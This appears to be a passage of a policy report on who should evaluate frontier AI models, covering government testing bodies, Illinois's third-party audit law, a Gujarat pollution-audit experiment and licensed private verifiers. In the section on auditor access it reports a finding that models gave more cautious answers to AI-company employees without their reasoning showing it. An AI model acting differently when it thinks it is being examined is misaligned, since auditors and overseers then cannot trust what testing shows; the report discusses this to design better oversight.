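| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | About $80 million a year from the government | By agreement with developers | None |
| US center (CAISSI) | Part of the Commerce Department, with no statute of its own | $10 million a year from the government | By agreement with developers | None of its own |
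| EU AI Office | The AI Act | The European Commission's budget | Can demand documents and, if these are not enough, access to the model | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| New York's office | The RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Part of the state's financial regulator | Receives incident reports | None |

The EU's powers to test models under the AI Act have been available since August 2026. A company that refuses access to its model risks the same fines as one that breaks the Act's other rules. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the testing. Developers can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to examine it, so these powers do not amount to a licensing requirement.

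An evaluation body with legal powers still needs staff who can use them. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office must also carry out the rest of the AI Act. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff that year.

Unlike the other bodies, New York's office will mostly work with developers' frameworks and incident reports. Its parent, the Department of Financial Services, has long covered its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises.

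The US center's $10 million equals a little over four hours of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales. Yet the center takes part in the federal review of new models under Executive Order 14409. In September President Trump also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, and a center of this size could not do much of the monitoring.

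### Staff who come from the labs

Few people outside the leading companies know how to test a frontier model, so public evaluators hire from those companies and lose staff to them. Geoffrey Irving, who became the UK institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Experience like this makes the tests better, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company later may go easy on it, and people who trained in the same few labs may share blind spots.

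Better pay would make company jobs less tempting to evaluators. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a discussion draft from June 2026 that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have let the US center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. Congress could also restrict where evaluators work after they leave. A two-year ban on joining any AI company would deter many of the people the center needs. A narrower rule would stop staff from testing a former employer's models, or from moving straight to a company whose model they had just tested.

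The Federation of American Scientists proposes assigning evaluations to federally funded research and development centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These nonprofit laboratories work under long-term agreements with a government sponsor that restrict outside work, so they take no money from the developers they would assess. Several already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

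The proposal deals well with the laboratories' income but less well with their staff's careers, because an engineer at Lincoln Laboratory can also leave for OpenAI. The proposal adds another step between the developer and the agencies. The Federation considers this manageable, but a delay would hurt a newcomer waiting to launch more than it would hurt Google.

### Access as a favor

A tester that needs a company's permission to examine its models has a reason to soften its criticism. If the UK institute publishes a harsh report on one OpenAI model, the company can withhold the next one or provide it only a few days before launch, leaving little time to find problems. Incumbents could also influence what the public learns by offering models only for the tests they expect to pass.

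There is little sign of this in the UK institute's dealings with OpenAI. About two months after the unfavorable September report, the institute published results for a newer OpenAI model, again tested with its safeguards off. But one company's conduct over two months is weak evidence, and outsiders can't see which requests a developer has refused.

Governments can test some products without the developer's permission. The US government buys cars from dealers for its safety ratings, so carmakers cannot keep a model out of the crash tests. Similarly, an AI evaluator can open an ordinary account to test a released model, or download an open-weight one. The US center did not need Z.ai's permission to assess its GLM-5.2 model, and it could have tested the model with its safeguards removed. A closed developer can refuse that kind of test, so a voluntary system tends to expose the weaknesses of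 open-weight models more fully than those of their closed competitors.

If the law required developers to give government evaluators access to their models, evaluators would not have to depend on the companies' goodwill. The strictest American proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a model, openly or commercially, without complying. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol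 Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The program would try to measure how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of the model's operators and a significant erosion of economic competition. Testers would try to break a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. Each developer would get a formal report on its own model. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and update it every year.

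The bill bans companies that stay out of the program from releasing models, but it has no provision for a model that does badly in the tests. A developer could hand over everything, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The bill also doesn't define taking part or set a deadline for finishing a test. If the department counted developers as taking part only once testing was over, the program would in effect be a licensing system, and Lab B would face an open-ended wait.

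The bill also has no revenue or spending threshold, so every developer above the compute threshold has the same duties. Its fine starts at $1 million a day, which is 1.8 percent of Lab A's daily sales and more than four and a half times Lab B's. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would be fairer to newcomers and harder for incumbents to absorb.

Handing over weights also creates a security risk, because the department could end up holding copies of every leading American model and become an obvious target for spies. The bill contains no specific duty to protect those copies. The EU's approach of requesting access as needed carries less of this risk. Congress could combine compulsory access with testing on the developer's computers, under a short statutory deadline, and require copies of the weights only if the company obstructs the test.

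### Political direction

Independence from companies is of little use if politicians decide what the evaluator may find. The US center has been in a weak position to resist political pressure. A director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is now also the center's acting director.

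On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change.

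The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the center might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

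Both accounts describe control moving toward the White House, but neither shows that anyone changed a finding. The lack of published reports on some systems is a more concrete problem, because the public can't check or learn from evaluations it can't see. The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

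Political control could help an incumbent or hurt it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the export controls on Anthropic's models in June and the limit on OpenAI's release both ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Companies the size of Anthropic and OpenAI can negotiate with the White House, but a start-up might not know whom to contact there.

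Several bills would establish the center or its duties more firmly in law. The House Science Committee advanced one by Representative Obernolte in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under the text from the House Science Committee (2026), the Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint the center's director. The June discussion draft also left the choice to the Secretary. Such a law would make the center harder to abolish but would not protect its director from the pressures of 2026.

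The FRONTIER Act never mentions the center and instead gives the main jobs to an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would also appoint. Every other under secretary in the department needs the Senate's approval. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* suggests that the exception is a naming quirk, because the earlier draft gave much the same job to the center's director. Either way, the Commerce Secretary alone could appoint and remove the main federal official for frontier AI.

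Senate confirmation would make a nominee disclose ties to the industry and answer questions in public. It would not stop a president from firing the person later, and confirmation fights could leave the post empty for months. A duty to publish would probably do more. Congress could require the center to release every completed evaluation within 60 days, with redactions for security, and to notify the relevant committees whenever someone outside the center asks it to delay or change one.

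The FRONTIER Act puts tighter limits on the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* sets out the steps:

1. A provisional order can follow a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
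3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.
4. Congress receives a copy of every order.

No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, which would make a repeat of the June episode harder. An administration might still defend export controls on other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

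Even a limited order could put a newcomer out of business. A 45-day order followed by a 90-day one would last 135 days, and Lab B would spend about $370 million in that time. That may be justified if the danger is real, but it makes the quality of the evidence very important, and the bill provides no public laboratory to supply that evidence.

### Who pays the evaluator

Both government funding and fees can compromise an evaluator. Politicians can cut a budget that depends on a yearly vote, and an evaluator that relies on fees gets its income from the companies it tests. The June draft would have combined the two by authorizing $100 million a year for the US center from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, and letting it collect fees from large developers and private verifiers.

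The way a fee is calculated determines which companies it hurts. If Labs A and B were the only payers and had to raise $100 million, equal fees would charge each lab $50 million, which is 62.5 percent of Lab B's revenue and 0.25 percent of Lab A's. Fees proportional to revenue would charge each lab about 0.5 percent of its revenue, or $400,000 for Lab B and $99.6 million for Lab A.

The proportional fee is clearly better for competition, but the evaluator would get nearly all its fee income from one company. A real system would have more payers, though not many more large ones. The remedy is to separate the evaluator's budget from what each company pays. Developers could pay into the Treasury under a fixed formula, and Congress could set the evaluator's budget several years ahead. If a company then shrank or threatened to leave the country, the Treasury would bear any loss of fees and the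 evaluator would not have to cut staff.

### The case for a new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart think Congress should create a new expert agency with a broader role than a testing center. It would require safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. They describe a "regulatory debt" that has grown because the government applies laws written for other industries to technology companies, much as programmers patch bad code until they can't safely add anything more. The export controls of June are one such patch.

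The competition mandate is the part most relevant to the entrenchment critique. An agency responsible only for safety has little reason to care whether a rule drives out Lab B, but one also responsible for competition would have to weigh that loss and could act on the incumbents' other advantages. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that companies use cloud infrastructure to train models on data from the web and data brokers, and that people reach AI through search engines, browsers and app stores. Rules for a few frontier developers do not cover those markets.

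A broad mandate also gives more groups a reason to seek influence, as Ball warned about any central regulator. OpenAI could argue in one proceeding that strict testing protects the public and in another that a newcomer's cheaper model undercuts safety. An agency that both tests models and enforces the rules would also expose its own mistake if it candidly reported that a model it had let through was dangerous.

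The US National Transportation Safety Board offers a model for government AI evaluators. It investigates plane crashes but cannot write or enforce aviation rules, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticize the department freely. A similar AI evaluator would have a legal right to test models and a duty to publish its findings, while a separate agency decided whether to act. The evaluator could then criticize the regulator as well as the companies.

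## Audits by independent third parties

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the act as the first state law with such a mandate.

An auditor can tell outsiders whether a company kept the promises in its published safety plan, even if the auditor has no power to delay a release. Private auditors also spare governments from building a large technical staff. But someone has to pay the auditors, and few people can do the work.

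### Compliance, adequacy and testing

Suppose a company's framework promises that two outside teams will try to break a model's safeguards before release. A compliance review would check whether two teams did so, whether both were from outside the company, and whether they finished before release. An adequacy review would assess whether two teams are enough for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Testing the model would mean attacking the safeguards directly.

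*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes this distinction between compliance and adequacy and argues for outside compliance reviews. By then, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader role for auditors, who would verify a company's safety claims and also judge its systems and practices against regulations and industry best practice. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, a new AI auditing institute, and several co-authors work for groups that would do the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the field well but stand to benefit from its growth.

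The laws differ in which of these checks they require from outsiders:

| Rule | Compliance with the company's own plan | Adequacy of the plan | Tests of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | None required | None required | Company discloses how far outsiders took part |
| Illinois | Yearly audit from 2028 | None required | Company discloses how far outsiders took part |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yearly audit for the middle tier | Licensed verifiers for the top tier | Part of the verifiers' work, if they choose |
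| EU Code of Practice | No outside audit; the AI Office supervises | No outside audit; the AI Office supervises | Independent outside evaluation, if the company can find a qualified evaluator |

A company can pass a compliance audit with a poor plan. The company whose framework SaferAI scored at 8 percent could have received a clean compliance report for following it. Audits give companies another reason to write vague plans, because an auditor can rarely show that a company has broken a vague promise.

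Still, a compliance audit would have been useful in the dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to internal records could have established how OpenAI interpreted the disputed wording before the release, when no one had yet accused it of a violation.

### What the Illinois statute requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers above the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Revenue is measured over the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue passed $500 million during 2029 would qualify on January 1, 2030, and have to hire an auditor by about April 1.

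The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The Illinois duty to publish a framework also starts on January 1, 2028, so an auditor who began work that day would have no record of compliance with it to examine. Useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of the risks from internal use, misleading statements and redactions. Section 10 requires a company to follow its framework as well as publish it, so the auditor has to examine the company's conduct. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so an auditor would see how the company plans to respond to incidents but has no clear duty to check whether it reported them all.

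Under the Act, the company hires its auditor without needing state approval. Neither may have "a financial interest in the other party", and the fee may not depend on the results. An auditor can serve the same company indefinitely, and its staff can go straight to a job there. The Act doesn't expressly forbid the auditor from selling the company other services, though a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest.

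Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm that brought in a few such experts could probably qualify.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are sensible for documents that describe how to defeat a model's safeguards, but they make it harder for an auditor to defend a critical finding later.

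The signed report must include:

- a description of whether the company substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have the power to do their jobs;
- the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the names of those involved, and any conflicts of interest.

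The assessment of internal controls is the most demanding part of the audit, and it requires more than checking documents. A good auditor could use it to show that a safety team had no real authority. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to give an opinion on whether the company's safeguards are sufficient.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials who request access also get a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to have some. But no clause entitles officials to an unredacted report, so without a lawsuit, those who enforce the law may see no more than the public does.

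The auditor can check whether the company's earlier redactions to its framework were justified, because the redaction rules are part of Section 10. But the company redacts the audit report after the auditor has signed it, so the audit doesn't cover those redactions. Lawmakers could require the auditor to state whether the redactions to the report are reasonable. METR did something similar for a published Anthropic safety document after reading the full version.

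A company that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A company could save money by breaking the law if a thorough audit cost more than the penalty, although few companies would want the bad publicity. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report.

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such condition. The federal audits must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in Illinois, and must cover both the company's risk assessments and its incident reporting. Covering incident reporting appears to go beyond what Illinois requires of its own audits. The condition would stop companies from avoiding audits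 by complying with a lighter federal standard, but it would have no effect if Congress displaced the Illinois law altogether, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### When the company pays its own auditor

Illinois bars a company from paying an auditor more for a favorable report, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor who wants to keep the work therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if the company never asks. The company also has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor, because a finding that it broke its framework gives the attorney general grounds to seek a penalty.

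The best-known warning about auditors' independence comes from accounting. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit it and $27 million for consulting. As Brundage and colleagues explain, the firm was judging work it had helped design. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited, but those companies still chose and paid their auditors.

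A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. That is worrying for AI, because any auditor will have few potential clients. If five developers needed audits and one firm did all of them, losing a single client would cost it about a fifth of its income.

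Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, funds run by a regulator, large customers and an industry-wide levy. Insurers have good reason to want accurate reports because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but some currently refuse to cover AI-related harm. The paper recommends no particular payment model and notes that there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work; the strongest evidence comes from a very different industry.

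### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

The rules were stricter on paper than those in Illinois. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports.

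The third-party pollution audits studied in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) had little effect. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

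1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges revisited the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

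Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison. About 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles:

| Plants | Auditors' readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Back-check readings in the same range |
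|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the new system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the number of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The change in air pollution was small and could have been chance. The size of the overall effect depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of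 readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to cover the measurements, and higher pay without back-checks could leave room for bribes.

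### How much of this applies to AI

The Gujarat result most relevant to Illinois is that the same firms became more honest when their incentives changed. Gujarat had had rules about competence and conflicts of interest for more than a decade, but false reports were still widespread. Such rules make up most of the Illinois safeguards, and Illinois has not changed the payment arrangement.

The state could change that without creating a new system. The Act already makes large developers pay a share of its administrative costs. Lawmakers could add audit fees to that charge and have the agency pay auditors a fixed rate. Someone would still need to know what a good audit costs, since a fee set too low would bring back the cheap audits that Gujarat had before the experiment.

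Back-checks would be harder to copy for AI audits. An engineer can sample the same chimney two weeks later with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. An AI auditor has to judge whether a company followed its own plan, which is often loosely worded, and two honest auditors may disagree. But a second team could repeat parts of an audit. If the first auditor verified 50 statements about a release, the second team could recheck ten at random by reading the same logs or rerunning the tests on a saved copy of the model. A public evaluator could do this with far fewer people than a full audit needs.

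Random assignment would also be harder to use for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment and where the work, measuring pollution, is a standard skill. The few groups that examine frontier models have different specialties, so a lottery might send biologists to audit a company's computer security. Each new assignment would expose a developer's secrets to people who had just worked for its rival. A regulator could instead choose among qualified firms, so that the company does not pick its own auditor.

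Gujarat's plants had reason to fear an accurate audit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits. Illinois's largest penalty is $3 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue. An accurate AI audit might still matter to customers and legislators, but the Gujarat experiment is weak evidence that it would change what the company does.

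### Who could do the audits

Soon after Pritzker signed the law, the Chicago Tribune opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objected that it "describes a profession that does not exist". That is a little too strong, because Brundage and colleagues describe a small field that grew quickly in the years before their paper came out in January. They estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was larger than both combined, so a large share of the total worked for governments.

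The groups also specialize. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods for examining a model's internal workings. In December 2025 eight organizations, including METR, AVERI and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to develop common standards. All eight are in the United States or Britain.

Most independent evaluators test models, whereas the Illinois statute requires an audit of compliance and internal controls. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Accounting and security firms routinely examine internal controls but have much less experience with risks such as models that deceive their developers. The first Illinois auditors may therefore be partnerships between these firms and model evaluators, which the statute allows. In *These three states laid the foundation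 for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work much like financial accounting firms. If large accounting firms take the lead, they will bring both their experience and their habit of relying on checklists.

The field has roughly a year and a half to prepare between the Illinois law's passage and the start of the audit duty, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance, from AAL-1, the best current practice, to AAL-4, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They think existing talent could probably cover the industry at the lower levels. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so an Illinois audit will not be able to rule out a determined attempt to mislead the auditor.

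Most of the money for third-party audits comes from philanthropy and from the companies under assessment. People also move between the companies, the funders and the groups that advise on oversight. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another the California office that receives incident reports, and two the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Dean Ball, an adviser to the report, now works at OpenAI. These ties don't show bias, and a field this small could hardly avoid them. But they mean that a rule against shared financial interests covers only a small part of the ties between auditors and companies.

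### What auditors get to see

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field, most outside assessors had little more access than an ordinary customer. They sent prompts to a model and studied the answers. A few got early access, usually no more than a few weeks before launch and sometimes only days. Companies seldom showed assessors the model's written reasoning, and almost never its training data or internal workings. Private contracts set the terms, which varied from case to case.

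The Illinois right to "all materials reasonably necessary" would improve on this considerably, but the statute has no express right to interview staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Jacek Krywko of *Scientific American* that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless as none. Krywko's article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, covers a September 2026 proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact sensitive material, but not because a finding was unfavorable.

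Embedding evaluators in companies would solve the interview problem but could weaken their independence. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects embedded evaluators to befriend the people they are judging. Both objections are reasonable, but an auditor who visits for a week may never learn which questions to ask. Bank supervisors face the same choice. A fixed term of perhaps two years, followed by a temporary ban on joining the company, would limit these friendships while preserving access. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

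Even an auditor with full access can get a misleading picture of a model. In August Transluce reported that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on the user's inferred identity, and gave more cautious answers to AI company employees. The written reasoning of newer models no longer showed that they had recognized the person. An auditor who tests a model from inside the company may therefore see it at its most cautious. Records of what the model did for ordinary customers, with private details removed, would be a useful check.

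Auditors also lack an agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Illinois auditors who look for "best practices" will mostly find those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the longest record of outside testing. A newcomer that organizes its safety work differently may have to explain its approach to an auditor who has only seen those companies' methods.

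### What audits cost a newcomer

Nobody has published typical fees for a frontier AI audit, but much of the cost is probably fixed, because an auditor has to read a company's framework, interview its staff and examine its controls however many customers it has. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might give up on launching products.

Illinois avoids that problem with its revenue threshold, which would exempt Lab B in the earlier examples. The FRONTIER Act would require Lab B to get an audit. The lab could afford the fee but might struggle to find an auditor. The established audit groups already know the leading companies, and they tend to choose work by how risky a system is and how much they can learn from it. Both criteria favor the incumbents. A company with 90 days to hire an auditor could find that none of the qualified ones were available.

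An exempt company may still want an audit if customers prefer companies that have passed one. Public money could help pay for it. A levy of 0.05 percent on Lab A's $20 billion in yearly revenue would raise $10 million, enough for five audits if each cost $2 million. If the state paid the auditor directly, small companies also could not use control of the fee to choose a lenient auditor.

Europe offers small companies help instead of an exemption. Its Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent evaluators test any model above the systemic-risk threshold, including after release, as far as they can find qualified ones. The AI Office's help in finding evaluators could be valuable to a European start-up, since the Evaluator Forum's founders are all based elsewhere, but the start-up may still have to pay for the evaluation.

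The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator matters more. It keeps a start-up from breaking the code just because it is still waiting for an evaluator. But an incumbent could also use the exception to avoid an audit, by offering evaluators too little time or access and then reporting that nobody suitable had agreed. The AI Office could prevent this by allowing the exception only for companies that first asked the Office to find an evaluator and then offered that evaluator reasonable terms.

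## Licensed private verifiers and industry-run standards bodies

An auditor in Illinois will report whether a company followed its own safety plan, but nobody has to judge whether the plan was good enough. Several proposals would have government-licensed private organizations make that judgment. Federal bills call such a body an independent verification organization, or IVO. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body.

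### Regulatory markets

The licensing idea goes back to a 2019 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The latest version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), argues that legislators and agencies cannot turn broad goals into technical requirements quickly enough for AI. It also argues that if they leave the details to industry standards groups, private companies end up making choices about values that elected governments should make. The paper cites research showing that industry groups sent an average of 60 to 65 percent of the responses to draft American accounting standards.

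Their solution divides the work:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, as a number or a principle. For self-driving cars this could be a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators, for-profit or nonprofit, that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the field must buy the services of one of them. That regulator can impose requirements on its customers and, if the government authorizes it, collect fines.
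4. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the license of any regulator that falls short.

Companies can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on safety, because each must achieve the required outcome to keep its license. Hadfield and Clark think governments are badly placed to build tools for testing AI, and hope the chance of profit will draw investors and engineers into building them.

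One of their examples concerns the risk that models help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer, open or closed, needs a contract with a licensed company that tries to break models' safeguards. No one can yet measure this risk well, so a panel of experts would at first judge license applicants against a general principle. Applicants would have to provide high confidence that even the best current attacks could not make a model useful to terrorists seeking biological toxins. The panel would add specific measures as it gained experience.

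The scheme makes most sense in a field with many companies. In Hadfield and Clark's example, a government supervises five or ten regulators instead of directly supervising 1,000 AI companies. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, and only the five or so in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would need a licensed verifier. With five verifiers, the government would have as many organizations to supervise as before. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition among regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI.

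### A voluntary version

Ball's 2025 framework borrows heavily from this idea but lets developers choose whether to take part. A developer that opts in must meet the technical standards of a private governance body, which audits it once a year. In return, nobody can sue the developer for injuries or losses that users cause by misusing its models. People can still sue it over its own use of a model, or if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

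Ball compares AI to the telephone network, noting that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also worries that, without liability protection, judges and juries with no expertise would set the first real safety standards case by case. A legislature that found complete protection too generous could limit it to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

A government commission would license and investigate the private bodies and could revoke their licenses, but it would have no broad power to write rules. Ball wants several bodies because competition should slow the usual growth in complexity and cost. One might specialize in start-ups that adapt other companies' models, and another in open-weight developers, whose safety work differs from that of closed companies.

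Competition among verifiers also offers some protection from capture. If OpenAI gained undue influence over one of four verifiers, its rivals could use the other three, whereas they would have no alternative to a single regulator.

The legal protection, however, is worth more to a large company than to a small one. Suppose certification costs $2 million a year and misuse lawsuits would cost any developer 1 percent of its revenue. Lab A from the earlier examples, with $20 billion in revenue, would pay $2 million to avoid $200 million in claims. Lab B, with $80 million, would pay $2 million to avoid $800,000, so it would be better off without certification. It would then be open to misuse lawsuits while competing against a certified rival that was protected from them. Ball expects certification to matter a great deal to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, which would add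 to Lab B's disadvantage. Fees proportional to revenue would remove most of that disadvantage.

### Shopping for the easiest regulator

A company that chooses its regulator has good reason to choose a lenient one. If enough companies do this, the regulators will compete to be lenient.

Ball proposes a shared penalty to discourage companies from choosing lenient bodies. Suppose Companies A and B both use the most lenient body on the market, and one of B's models causes a major harm that the body should have prevented. The commission can revoke the body's license, and both companies then lose their legal protection. This should lead careful companies to avoid a body that has careless customers.

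The threat of losing a license works best when each body has a small share of the market. If one body certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and officials might well decide this was too disruptive. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct.

Hadfield and Clark rely on measuring outcomes. This could work for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. If a strict regulator's customers had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax regulator's customers had a 2 percent chance, the strict regulator would have a 95 percent chance of a clean record after five years and the lax one a 90 percent chance. The government could hardly tell the two apart by their records. It would have to examine their methods and repeat some of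 their tests, which requires the technical staff that the market in private regulators was supposed to make less necessary.

Hadfield and Clark agree that governments would still need their own experts, and they use two examples to warn against neglecting oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies faced neither legal liability for their errors nor formal government supervision. The Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to supervise Boeing properly before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

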